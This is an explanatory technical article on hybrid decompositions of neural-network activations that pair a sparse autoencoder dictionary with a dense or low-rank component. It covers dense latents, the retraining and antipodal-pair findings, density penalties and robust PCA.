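# Hybrid Decompositions of Neural Network Activations: A Sparse Dictionary plus a Dense or Low-Rank Component

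## Sparse dictionaries and the form of a hybrid model

A hybrid decomposition describes a neural network's activations as the sum of a sparse dictionary and a dense component. The dictionary is a large set of directions, and each input uses only a few of them. The dense component is usually a handful of directions or a simple linear map, and it contributes on every input. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies what computations trained networks perform, have built hybrids mainly for language models. They add the dense component because dictionaries trained without one keep learning some directions that are active much of the time and hard to interpret.

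### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google used in much of this research, the list has 2,304 entries, so an activation is a point in a 2,304-dimensional space. Most of the research focuses on the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, describe the stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones, and say that any single sublayer typically contributes only a small fraction of it.

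Interpreting an activation one entry at a time fails because single neurons often respond to unrelated things. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction, meaning a particular combination of neurons.

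A space of n dimensions holds at most n directions at exact right angles, but far more at nearly right angles. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√2,304 = 1/48, or 0.02. Features that lie along such directions interfere with one another slightly, and the interference stays tolerable as long as only a few features are present at once. If networks represent features this way, an interpreter should look for many more directions than there are dimensions and expect few of them to be active on any one token.

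### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a one-hidden-layer network that learns such a set of directions from examples. It takes an activation x and computes

z(x) = σ(W x + c)

x̂ = b + D z(x)

The first line is the encoder. The matrix W and the bias c produce one number, called the pre-activation, for each hidden unit, or latent. The function σ sets most pre-activations to zero and leaves none negative. The second line is the decoder. It multiplies each latent's value by that latent's atom, which is a direction in activation space, and adds the results to a constant vector b. The atoms are the columns of D and together form the dictionary. The output x̂ is the reconstruction.

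The sparsity budget is the number of nonzero entries in z for one token, written as L0, or as k where the designer fixes it in advance. SAE designs differ mainly in how σ enforces this budget. For example, if four latents have pre-activations of 3.0, 0.4, −1.2 and 2.1, a ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves three latents active. TopK, the rule in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), keeps the k largest values, so with k = 1 only the 3.0 remains. JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold and passes values above it unchanged. With every threshold at 0.5, it keeps 3.0 and 2.1.

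Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) explain in *Jumping Ahead* why the threshold helps. When a feature is absent, its latent's pre-activation is often slightly above zero, and a ReLU lets these false positives through. Lowering the encoder bias removes them but also shrinks every genuine value. A threshold separates deciding whether a latent is active from estimating how strongly it activates. They train the SAE on the loss ‖x − x̂‖² + λL0, where λ is the penalty for each active latent, so L0 can vary from token to token. Plain TopK keeps the same number of latents, k, for every token. BatchTopK, from *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), fixes only the average over a batch, and the number of latents used per token in that paper ranged from one to more than 80.

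In all of these designs, allowing fewer active latents generally worsens reconstruction at a fixed dictionary size. Enlarging the dictionary reduces this tradeoff, and dictionaries have grown very large. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports a dictionary of 34 million latents for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, of which roughly 12 million were live. These are not counts of the model's features. Lieberum and colleagues call the learned directions "latents" to distinguish them from the features the model may actually use, and they expect many of the more than 30 million latents in their own release to overlap.

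### Mean, principal components and rank

The constant b is usually close to the mean activation, so the dictionary only has to describe how a token's activation differs from the mean. A two-dimensional example can define the mean and the other quantities that hybrids use. The four activations (20, 6), (20, 4), (0, 6) and (0, 4) have mean (10, 5), and subtracting it leaves (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1).

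The principal components of such centred points are the orthogonal directions along which the points vary most, in order of variance. In the toy case, the first component (PC1) is horizontal, with a variance of 100, and the second (PC2) is vertical, with a variance of 1. PC1 therefore accounts for 100/101, or about 99%, of the total variance.

The rank of a linear map is the number of independent directions that its outputs can occupy. For example, the map that keeps a point's horizontal coordinate and sets the vertical one to zero has rank 1, because every output lies on a single line. A rank-24 map on Gemma 2 2B compresses 2,304 numbers to 24 and then expands them back to 2,304, which takes about 110,000 weights, compared with 5.3 million for an unrestricted map. The low-rank map uses the same 24 directions on every token, whereas an SAE with 24 active latents may use a different 24 on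 each token, drawn from many thousands. The map's coefficients can have either sign, but the SAE's are never negative.

### Two measures of error

The fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU, is the mean squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations:

FVU = mean ‖x − x̂‖² / mean ‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the mean activation. Always answering with the mean scores 1, and a perfect reconstruction scores 0. Now suppose a reconstruction of the four toy points gets every horizontal coordinate right and always returns 5 for the vertical one. Its squared error is 1 on each point, so its FVU is 1/101, about 0.01. It looks nearly perfect although it has missed the whole of the vertical variation. Content FVU exposes the miss by computing the same fraction only on what lies outside PC1, and here it equals 1/1, or 100%. The distinction has practical weight because PC1 can dominate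 real activations too, with up to 99.9% of the variance in the models that Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, examined.

Splice cost measures how much a reconstruction damages the model's own predictions. To compute it, one runs the model with the activation at one layer replaced by its reconstruction and records how much the next-token loss rises. The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If that probability falls from 0.5 to 0.4 after the replacement, the loss rises from 0.693 to 0.916, so the splice cost on that token is 0.223. Lieberum and colleagues call the average of this quantity delta LM loss and use it as their primary measure of fidelity.

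Neuronpedia's page *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* gives both measures for a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 latents, which reads the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. On average, 80.47 latents are active per token. The reconstruction explains 75% of the variance, an FVU of 0.25. Splicing it into the model raises the loss by 0.11, from 2.94 to 3.05, which means the typical probability of the correct next token drops by about a tenth. Removing the activation entirely raises the loss to 12.44. A reconstruction can thus miss a quarter of the variance and still preserve most of what the later layers use.

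The two measures diverge because FVU weights each direction by its variance, regardless of how much the model uses it. Lieberum and colleagues found roughly comparable FVU at the three kinds of site they studied, but splicing in reconstructions consistently raised the model's loss more in the residual stream. They conjecture that even small errors there have large effects because everything downstream reads from the stream.

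### Dense latents

The density of a latent is the share of tokens on which it is active. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, call a latent dense when it is active on more than 10% of tokens, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues use the same threshold for high-frequency latents. The densities of all the latents in an SAE add up to its mean L0, so the average density in the Neuronpedia example is 80.47/16,384, or about 0.5%. A latent at the 10% threshold is therefore active about twenty times as often as the average latent in that SAE.

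Dense latents are rare. In dictionaries of about 131,000 latents, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that fewer than 0.06%, or fewer than 80, fired on more than 10% of tokens. But dense latents make up a much larger share of the active latents than of the dictionary. Twenty latents that each fire on a third of all tokens would fill, on average, nearly seven of the 80 active places.

High-frequency latents are harder to interpret. People usually interpret a latent by collecting the tokens on which it fires and looking for what they have in common. For a latent that fires once in a thousand tokens, the common element may be a particular bridge or grammatical construction, and knowing that the latent is active gives about 10 bits of information about the token (the base-2 logarithm of 1,000). For a latent that fires on a third of all tokens, the figure is 1.6 bits, so a description broad enough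 to cover all of those tokens gives little information about any one of them. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found high-frequency latents less interpretable than others, although interpretability improved as they made the SAE sparser.

A non-negative code also needs two latents for a dense signal that a single signed coefficient could describe. Suppose the model tracks how far along the sentence each token is, and this signal runs from negative to positive along one line. Since latents cannot be negative, the SAE needs one atom for the positive half and an opposite atom for the negative half. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives this for data that vary along only one line, where the optimal SAE has one latent if the variable is sparse and two with opposite atoms if it is dense. In a TopK model, one of the pair takes one of the k active slots on almost every token.

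Dense latents reappear after retraining unless researchers first remove the directions that these latents span. One response is to penalise density directly. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a later release of SAEs for the Gemma 3 models, added a secondary penalty on high-frequency latents to the training loss. Hybrid models instead represent the dense structure outside the dictionary.

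### The general hybrid form

Every hybrid for activations fits one equation:

x = b + L(x) + D z(x) + e

Here b is the mean, or a learned constant close to it, L(x) is the dense component, D z(x) is the sparse part, and e is the error, defined as whatever the other three terms leave over. In an ordinary SAE, L is zero. Because e is defined this way, the equation holds for every choice of b, L, D and z, so we learn nothing about the network from it until we restrict the terms and measure the results.

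In the toy case, let L keep the horizontal coordinate of each centred point. Then (20, 4) is the mean (10, 5), plus (10, 0) from L, plus 1 times the atom (0, −1), with no error. Two atoms, (0, 1) and (0, −1), are enough to rebuild all four points with one latent active on each. Without L, an SAE limited to one active latent per token needs four atoms to rebuild the points exactly, one for each combination of left or right with up or down. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove more generally that when each latent has a single direction, an SAE splits multi-dimensional features across several latents.

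The restriction on L matters most. A hybrid limits L by its rank or by the information it may use, because an unrestricted linear map of x could return x − b exactly. The error would then be zero with an empty dictionary, and we would learn nothing about the network. The skip transcoders of McDougall and colleagues avoid this problem by predicting the output of an MLP sublayer, the small feed-forward network inside each layer, from the sublayer's input. They use a sparse part, a bias and a linear term W_skip x. Copying the input does not solve this task, so W_skip can be a full matrix without making the sparse part redundant.

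### Three design choices

The narrowest choice of L is the projection on PC1. Delisle and Tan use L(x) = v vᵀ(x − b), where v is the unit vector along PC1. Others take several leading components, or learn a map of rank r, which is a low-rank path. Deng, Jin and colleagues, in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, train a small linear bottleneck in parallel with the SAE, with rank 24 in their main example. L may also predict x from something else, such as the identity of the token, the preceding context or the activation at an earlier layer. The dictionary then models the part of x that L does not predict.

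L can be fixed before training or trained jointly with the dictionary. Delisle and Tan fix it by subtracting the mean of five million activations, estimating PC1 from the first 50,000, and removing the projection onto PC1 from every activation before they train the SAE. The dense component therefore depends only on the data, not on the SAE's random initialization or sparsity budget. But PC1 is the direction of highest variance, and a few tokens with enormous values along a direction can give it high variance even if most tokens don't use it.

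In joint training, as in the bottleneck of Deng and colleagues, gradient descent determines what each path represents. The budget counts active latents but not L, so training tends to route through L whatever a few directions can represent. Comparing the hybrid with an ordinary SAE at equal k is slightly unfair, since the hybrid has extra coefficients. Delisle and Tan controlled for this by comparing 63 latents plus the PC1 coefficient with a standard SAE using 64 latents.

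The last design choice is whether to add L(x) back to the reconstruction. A bypass removes L(x) before the dictionary receives the activation and restores it afterwards. Delisle and Tan restore both PC1 and the mean before the later layers run, because the model uses the PC1 signal for attention sinks, tokens that draw heavy attention largely regardless of their content. Without this step, the drop in model performance from splicing in the reconstruction would reflect the deletion of L as well as the dictionary's own errors. Sun and colleagues deleted the directions spanned by dense latents and trained a new SAE on the rest, deliberately leaving the component out to see what the new dictionary would learn without it. Bypass alone does not keep the two parts strictly separate. Delisle and Tan remove PC1 from the SAE's input but leave its decoder unconstrained, so the dictionary can still write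 a little along PC1.

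## Dense latents and the retraining experiment

A hybrid decomposition models the dense part of an activation with a separate component, which makes sense only if activations have a dense part. Dense latents in an SAE may reflect such a part, but they could also be an artifact of SAE training. If they are an artifact, a better training method would remove them, and a dense component would only capture the artifact.

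Sun and colleagues designed their retraining experiment to separate these explanations, and also tried to work out what dense latents represent. Earlier in 2025, a team at Google DeepMind had started from the opposite suspicion and changed the training loss to prevent dense latents from forming.

### Deleting the dense directions and training again

Sun and colleagues trained a TopK SAE on the residual stream at layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, using one billion tokens of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. They measured how often each latent fired on 100 million tokens of C4, another web collection, and picked out the dense ones. The directions of these latents span a subspace, which is the set of all sums of multiples of those directions.

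They then removed that subspace from every activation. If the columns of a matrix Q are perpendicular unit vectors that cover the subspace, the operation is

x′ = x − QQᵀx

and x′ has no component left along any of the dense directions. In the toy case from the previous section, with the horizontal direction as the dense one, the centred point (10, 1) becomes (0, 1). Finally, they trained a new SAE from scratch on the altered activations.

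Deleting any subspace changes the data, so dense latents might disappear no matter which subspace is removed. As a control, the team instead removed the subspace of an equally large set of non-dense latents and trained a third SAE. They ran the comparison with dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

At both widths, dense latents formed when the activations were intact and when the control subspace was removed, but they largely failed to form when their own subspace was removed. Sun and colleagues report "virtually no dense latents" in their introduction but "much fewer" in their discussion of the density histograms, and the weaker phrase is safer to rely on.

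The new SAE could still have formed dense latents, because the densities in a TopK SAE always add up to k. Suppose k is 64 and dense latents used to fill ten of those places on average. After the deletion, other latents have to fill the ten places, and training could have made a few of them fire constantly. Instead, training spread the activations over latents that mostly have densities below 10%.

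Longer training doesn't remove dense latents either. Their number levels off within roughly the first 100,000 training steps, whereas latents caused by late optimisation noise would appear towards the end. A workshop forerunner, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, compares SAEs trained with different random seeds, which set their initial weights. The subspace spanned by the dense latents was robust to the choice of seed, but the individual latents were not. The data therefore seem to determine the subspace, while the directions the SAE learns within it seem to depend on the seed.

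### What the deletion can establish

The result counts against the idea that SAEs produce some dense latents whatever data they receive. The cause lies in the activations, but a training fault could also depend on something in the data. Leaving a direction with very high variance out of the reconstruction adds a lot of error, so an SAE will keep a latent firing along it even if no later layer uses that direction. That latent would also disappear if the direction were deleted. The retraining experiment therefore doesn't show that the model uses the dense subspace, and evidence of that has to come from the separate tests on particular latents.

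The experiment also doesn't show that the content of the subspace is dense, because removing a subspace removes any sparse content in it too. If fifty sparse features shared a few directions, and each were present on 1% of tokens independently of the others, at least one would be present on 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%, of tokens. An SAE that gave them one shared latent would have a dense latent, active on about 40% of tokens, even if the model had no dense features. Deleting the shared directions would eliminate that latent. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of sparse features, and they call distinguishing these from dense features an open challenge.

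The control also has a weakness, because it matches the number of latents removed but not the number of directions or the amount of variance. Dense latents tend to come in opposite pairs, so a hundred of them may span only about fifty directions, while a hundred unrelated latents span a hundred. The dense directions probably carry much more variance each, since they include one close to PC1. A random subspace with the same variance would be a stricter control. With the current one, the result could mean that dense latents depend on variance in general rather than on anything specific to those directions.

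The first version of the paper by Sun and colleagues reports the experiment for only one layer of one model. According to a summary of the revised version, the result also holds on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2, which would address much of the concern about Gemma. The choice of layer still matters because the last layer is unusual. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, the fraction of dense latents is stable from layer 5 to layer 23 and then rises in the last two layers.

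The dense subspace also changes with depth. Sun and colleagues compared the subspaces of different layers by their principal angles, which are near 0° for subspaces that overlap and near 90° for subspaces that have little in common. They counted only latents active on more than 20% of tokens, which made the pattern clearer. Layers 0 to 4 share one dense subspace, layers 10 to 22 share another, and the last few layers differ sharply from both. Subspaces built from 100 randomly chosen non-dense latents gave angles near 90° for every pair of layers, so not every set of latents shows this overlap. A dense component fitted at layer 12 could plausibly serve at layer 20, but it would fit layer 25 poorly.

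### Antipodal pairs

Many dense latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions, which Sun and colleagues call antipodal. A non-negative code needs such a pair to represent a dense signal that takes both signs along a single line. For example, suppose the signal along a unit vector u is 3 on one token and −2 on another. Latent A reads and writes along u, and latent B reads and writes along −u.

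On the first token, A has a pre-activation of 3 and B has −3. The ReLU sets B to zero, so the decoder returns 3u. On the second token, A has −2 and B has 2. The ReLU sets A to zero, so the decoder returns 2 × (−u) = −2u. Together the two latents can reconstruct any value on the line, and they are never active on the same token. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that most real dense latents also have an opposite partner with which they never co-occur.

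To measure the pattern across a whole dictionary, Sun and colleagues gave each latent i an antipodality score:

s_i = max over j ≠ i of cos(e_i, e_j) · cos(d_i, d_j)

e_i is the latent's encoder vector, the row of W that produces its pre-activation, and d_i is its atom. For opposite latents, the cosine between the encoder vectors and the cosine between the atoms are both near −1, so their product is near 1. A pair with cosines of −0.95 and −0.96 scores 0.91, and two unrelated latents with cosines of 0.02 score 0.0004. Two identical latents would also score 1, so the team checked for duplicates and found that scores approach 1 only when both cosines are near −1.

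The score rises strongly with density. Most dense latents score above 0.9, particularly those active on more than 30% of tokens. The trend also holds for a TopK SAE on layer 11 of GPT-2, a TopK SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and a Gemma Scope SAE on layer 16, so it isn't specific to one activation function or model.

The theory in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* also gives the density above which a line needs a pair of latents. It assumes an SAE penalised on the sum of its latent values, in the limit of perfect reconstruction. The penalty is then smallest when the bias b is at the median of the data, because the median minimises the total distance to all the points. For example, suppose five tokens have values 1, 2, 5, 6 and 9 along the line. With b at the median, 5, the distances add up to 4 + 3 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 12, and the SAE needs one latent for values above 5 and another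 for values below it. With b at the minimum, 1, one latent is enough, but the distances add up to 18.

When most tokens share the lowest value, one latent is enough. For the values 0, 0, 0, 4 and 6, the median is also the minimum, so a second latent would have nothing below it to cover. The line needs a pair only if the signal is active on more than half of all tokens. Each member of a pair covers one side of the median, so neither can be active on more than half of the tokens. This fits the observed range for dense latents, 10% to 50%. The match is only suggestive, because the Gemma Scope SAEs were trained with a penalty on the number of active latents, not on the sum of their values.

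*AbsTopK* (2025) introduced an SAE activation function that keeps the k latents of largest magnitude with their signs, so one latent can represent both directions along a line. According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, antipodal pairs disappeared when Sun and colleagues used this activation function. Requiring latents to be non-negative therefore explains the pairing, but it can't explain the density, because two latents that were each active on 45% of tokens become one signed latent active on about 90%.

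Signed latents may also have drawbacks. *AbsTopK* reports that they beat TopK and JumpReLU on a suite of probing and steering tasks across four language models. But *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that they reconstructed language-model and vision-model activations worse than TopK did, although their dictionaries were more stable. The paper suggests that a difference in training procedure may explain the conflict with the *AbsTopK* result.

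### Six classes of dense latent

If dense latents reflect something real in the model, at least some of them should have an identifiable function. Sun and colleagues looked for such functions in the Gemma Scope SAEs and sorted dense latents into six classes, each with an automated test and a cut-off chosen by judgement. They assigned any latent that passed two tests to the class whose test they trusted more.

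**Position.** Some latents track how far the current token is from a boundary in the text. The team took 5,000 stretches of text, each 1,024 tokens long, and projected every activation onto each dense latent's atom. They then measured Spearman's rank correlation between the projection and the distance from the last full stop, the last newline and the start of the input. This correlation is 1 when one quantity always rises with the other, and −1 when it always falls as the other rises. A latent counts as positional if the correlation is above 0.4 or below −0.4. They used the projection rather than the latent's own value because the direction may carry position even when the signal is too weak to cross the latent's threshold.

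Latents for sentence and paragraph position are common before layer 10, while latents for position in the whole input occur throughout the model. Full stops and newlines often come together, which makes sentence and paragraph latents hard to tell apart. In one check at layer 5, the team inserted extra newlines as formatting, and the paragraph latent did not respond to them. It apparently follows real paragraph breaks rather than newlines.

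**Context-binding.** Some pairs in the middle layers represent different things in different texts. One layer-12 pair separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one document, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model along one direction or the other while it wrote a continuation, then asked a second language model which side's examples the continuation resembled. For eleven pairs, the judge found 2% to 5% of continuations unclear when the examples came from the same text, and 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. This would fit directions that work like reusable registers, although they could also represent a general property that nobody can name.

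**Nullspace and entropy.** The unembedding is the matrix that turns the final residual stream into a score, or logit, for each possible next token. It barely responds to some directions, even though they hold a substantial part of the stream's length. Sun and colleagues computed the share of each latent's encoder vector that lies along the ten directions to which the unembedding responds least. At layer 25, this share is below 0.2 for 99.6% of latents. Of the rest, 75% are dense, and these make up 40% of all dense latents in that SAE.

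A direction that the unembedding ignores can still affect the prediction through normalisation. Before the unembedding, RMSNorm rescales the whole stream to a standard size. Suppose the useful part of the stream has length 3 and, rescaled on its own, would favour one of two tokens by a logit difference of 2, giving that token a probability of 0.88. Adding a component of length 4 along an ignored direction increases the total length to 5. After rescaling, the useful part is 3/5 of its former size, so the logit difference falls to 1.2 and the probability to 0.77. The prediction's entropy, a measure of its uncertainty, therefore rises.

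The team tested for this mechanism on 10,000 tokens. For each strongly aligned latent, they fixed the stream's component along the latent's direction at a constant and measured the change in output entropy. They compared these changes with the effects of doing the same for 50 randomly chosen latents. Some nullspace latents had a much larger effect than the random ones, and latent 14325 had by far the largest. Ablating the direction it shares with its antipodal partner lowered the entropy, as it would in the example. When the team froze the rescaling factor and repeated the ablation, the effect shrank substantially. This is the best causal evidence in the taxonomy, but it covers only part of the class, since some nullspace latents had a negligible effect on entropy.

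**Alphabet.** Some latents in the last layer raise or lower the logits of many tokens that start with the same letter. Multiplying a latent's atom by the unembedding gives its effect on each token's logit. A latent belongs to this class if at least 90 of the 100 tokens it affects most, in either direction, share an initial character. For example, latent 15287 is active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R.

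Layer 25 has 114 alphabet latents, but only 21 are dense. These make up 20% of the layer's dense latents, so it has about 105 dense latents in total. The other 93 alphabet latents fire less often, and some cover longer prefixes, such as one for "br" that fires on 0.6% of tokens. Both dense and sparse latents therefore carry the same kind of output signal. Sun and colleagues attribute this to feature splitting, in which SAEs divide a broad latent into narrower ones, possibly driven by how common each letter combination is.

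**Part of speech.** The fifth test uses 10,000 sentences from the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English with a part-of-speech label on every word. The team grouped nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs as "meaningful words" and measured how well being in this group predicts whether a latent fires. Their measure was the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. For many dense latents in early layers it is about 0.8, above the cut-off of 0.75. An AUC of 0.8 between two yes-or-no variables could mean, for example, that 80% of the tokens on which the latent fires are meaningful words and 80% of the tokens on which it is silent are not. The category fits these latents loosely, and they may respond to something that merely overlaps with it.

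**Principal component.** Most dense latents do not simply rebuild the leading principal components, even though those components hold a large share of the variance. One antipodal pair consistently lies close to PC1, with a cosine above 0.75, while the other dense latents have little of their length in the top five components. The PC1 pair persists when the sparsity budget or dictionary size changes, and nobody has found a clear meaning for it. Latents aligned with PC1 are also unstable, which bears on whether to remove PC1 before training. *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, a workshop paper by Stolfo, Wu and Sachan, had earlier reported dense latents that align with principal directions of variance, and likewise concluded that dense latents capture fundamental signals in the activations.

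Another group of dense latents has atoms that point along the decoder bias b. These latents adjust how much of b the reconstruction contains on each token. A hybrid could describe the same variation with a single signed coefficient on one fixed direction.

### How far the classes explain dense latents

The six classes cover less than half of the dense latents, which Sun and colleagues call the most notable limitation of their work. Their interpretations also come mainly from one family of JumpReLU SAEs on one model, with one dictionary size and one sparsity budget per layer. The classification therefore doesn't fully support the paper's title, which calls dense latents features. The evidence for that claim is strong for position and entropy, and for the letter signals in the last layer. For the unexplained majority, the claim rests on the retraining experiment, which can't distinguish a dense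 feature from an overlap of sparse ones.

Even where a class fits, the individual latent may be the wrong unit of analysis, because an SAE may learn mixtures of dense signals. Suppose the model stores two independent signals along perpendicular axes, and a token has the values 3 and 1. Atoms along the two axes reconstruct the point (3, 1) with two active latents, and so do atoms along the diagonals, with values of about 2.83 and 1.41. If the signals were sparse, many tokens would have only one of them, such as (3, 0). Sparsity would then favour the correct axes, which need one latent for such tokens, while the diagonals need two. Dense signals are almost always present together, so sparsity only weakly favours the correct axes.

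This would explain why different seeds give the same dense subspace but different dense latents. It may also explain why some latents correlate with both sentence and paragraph position, as Sun and colleagues suggest. So a finding that a particular latent encodes position is better read as a finding that the subspace does. Hybrids with a linear dense component represent the subspace as a whole, so they have no individual dense latents to interpret, but researchers still have to work out what the subspace contains.

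### Penalising density instead

The opposing view is that dense latents should be trained away. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this in *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* (2025), part of a longer post about the team's decision to give SAE research a lower priority. They started from the fact that the usual sparsity penalty depends only on mean L0, which is the sum of the latents' densities. Ten latents at 10% each give an L0 of 1, and so do one latent at 55% and nine at 5%. If a dense latent helps reconstruction, the penalty therefore doesn't discourage it any more than it discourages several sparser latents with the same total density. Much the same applies to TopK, which fixes the total directly.

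Their alternative keeps the L0 term and adds one proportional to the squared densities. Up to a constant factor, it has the form

Σ p_i + (1/p₀) Σ p_i²

where p_i is the density of latent i and p₀ sets the density at which the squared term takes over. With p₀ at 10%, the ten equal latents cost 1 + 1 = 2, and the uneven set costs 1 + 3.25 = 4.25. Rare latents pay almost nothing extra. The team preferred this to a purely quadratic penalty, which puts too little pressure on very rare latents and leads to a dictionary with neither very frequent nor very rare ones.

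They trained dictionaries of 131,000 latents on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. The penalty removed most high-frequency latents without noticeably changing the rest of the density histogram. At equal L0, reconstruction was slightly worse than with the standard JumpReLU loss but compared favourably with TopK and with Gated SAEs, which also separate whether a latent fires from how strongly it fires.

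The effect on interpretability depends on how one averages over latents. In the team's automated test, a language model writes a description of each latent from examples, then uses it to predict the latent's values on new text. The latent's score is the correlation between the predicted and true values. Uniform averages over latents showed no clear pattern, but they can hide low scores on a few dense latents. For example, if 990 latents with a density of 0.1% score 0.8 and ten latents with a density of 40% score 0.2, the uniform average is 0.79. Weighting each latent by its density gives 0.32, which is closer to the typical score of the latents active on a given token.

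With this weighting, the penalised SAEs tended to score better than standard JumpReLU SAEs, and Gated SAEs seemed to do best at low L0. Beyond a certain L0, the penalised SAEs became more interpretable as L0 rose, unlike the other designs, and the team had no good explanation for this. In the SAEs they examined latent by latent, interpretability fell as density rose, although the penalised version still had some interpretable frequent latents.

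Smith and colleagues were unsure whether the penalty is an improvement. They had not tested it on practical tasks such as probing or steering, and they thought that some of the latents it removes might represent meaningful directions that nobody has interpreted yet. They also worried that training might split one dense latent into several rarer latents that are just as hard to interpret, since this would lower the penalty. With p₀ at 10%, a latent active on 30% of tokens has a penalty of 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2. Six latents that divide the same tokens equally, at 5% each, have a total penalty of 0.3 + 0.15 = 0.45. No latent would be dense after the split, but the dense signal would still be there.

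A commenter on the post asked how the team could know that high-frequency latents were not the axes of a dense subspace or of a common multi-dimensional feature. Such latents would fire often and look uninterpretable at a glance, and splitting them would take the SAE further from the model's own features even if interpretability scores rose. The commenter also called the penalty ad hoc, since the ordinary sparsity loss at least relates to a defined quantity, the length of the shortest description of the activations.

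The team replied that something of this kind was "pretty plausible" and that they were sharing an idea rather than recommending a method. They defended ad hoc training losses because machine learning has often succeeded with them, provided the evaluation measures what one cares about. The commenter agreed with the principle but doubted that automated interpretability scores meet that condition.

The retraining result makes the commenter's worry more serious. If the dense subspace belongs to the activations, a penalty on the SAE doesn't remove it. The penalised SAE must either reconstruct the subspace with more, rarer latents or leave part of it in the error, and slightly worse reconstruction is compatible with both. Running the deletion on a penalised SAE could help distinguish these cases. If deleting the subspace also eliminated many of the SAE's moderately frequent latents, that would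 suggest the penalty had only divided the dense signal among them.

Sun and colleagues argue against penalties of this kind and suggest SAE designs that reserve capacity for dense subspaces. Deng and colleagues do this with a low-rank path, which also reduces the number of dense latents. The splitting example shows that this number can fall without any gain in understanding, so it isn't enough on its own to evaluate the low-rank path.

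## When a dense part and a sparse part can be told apart

A hybrid decomposition splits one observed vector into two parts that nobody can observe separately. Many pairs of parts add up to the same vector, so an accurate reconstruction doesn't show that the split is right. Before SAEs were in use, statisticians proved that the split is unique under certain conditions. Language-model activations mostly don't meet those conditions.

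### Robust principal component analysis

Candès, Li and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Principal Component Analysis?*, studied the simplest version. They start from a matrix M = L + S, where L has low rank and S is mostly zeros, and try to recover both parts without knowing the rank of L or the positions of the nonzero entries in S. In surveillance video, for example, each column of M is one frame, L is the stationary background and S contains the moving objects. Ordinary PCA is unreliable here because a single grossly wrong entry can move its estimate of L arbitrarily far. They solve this problem instead:

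minimise ‖L‖\* + λ‖S‖₁ subject to L + S = M

‖S‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of S. ‖L‖\* is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of L. Singular values measure how much a matrix stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions, and the rank is the number of nonzero singular values. Directly minimising the rank of L and the number of nonzero entries in S is computationally infeasible in general, so the two norms serve as tractable substitutes. The weight λ sets how heavily S is penalised relative to L.

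Some matrices have no unique split into L and S. Take a 100 × 100 matrix with a 1 in the top left corner and zeros everywhere else. It has rank 1, so it could be all L, and it has one nonzero entry, so it could be all S. The objective is 1 if the matrix is assigned to L and λ if it is assigned to S, and λ is 0.1 at the recommended value of 1/√n. The minimisation therefore assigns it to S, but only because λ is less than 1.

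Candès and colleagues exclude such cases with incoherence conditions, which require L to be spread out. If each column of M is one token's activation, no single activation entry or token can hold much more than an equal share of L's directions. The parameter μ measures how many times larger than an equal share the largest share is. For a rank-1 L in 2,304 dimensions, μ is 1 if L's direction weights all entries equally and 2,304 if it lies along one entry. Another condition prevents L from being concentrated in a few cells of the matrix.

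Activations can violate the condition on tokens. When a few tokens have very large values along one direction, those values form a rank-1 matrix concentrated in a few columns. This structure can accurately be called dense, because it needs only one direction, or sparse, because it occurs on few tokens.

S can also have low rank, if its nonzero entries all fall in a few columns. If the first column of S is the negative of the first column of L, and the rest of S is zero, then the first column of M is zero and no method can recover the values that cancelled. To rule this out, Candès and colleagues assume that the positions of the nonzero entries in S are random.

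Under these assumptions, minimising the objective with λ = 1/√n recovers both parts of an n × n matrix exactly, with probability at least 1 − cn⁻¹⁰ for some constant c. The rank of L can be as large as a constant times n/(μ log² n), and a constant fraction of the entries of S can be nonzero.

The randomness assumption matters a great deal. Candès and colleagues compare their theorem with an earlier guarantee that doesn't assume randomness. The earlier guarantee requires √(μr/n) times the largest number of nonzero entries in any column of S to be below 1/12, where r is the rank of L. With n = 2,304 and the best possible μ of 1, each column of S can have at most three nonzero entries if L has rank 1, and none if L has rank 24.

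### The version with a known dictionary

Robust PCA doesn't apply directly to SAEs, because it assumes that most entries of the sparse part are zero. An SAE's code is sparse, but an atom usually has nonzero values in all 2,304 entries, so a single active latent fills a whole column of the matrix.

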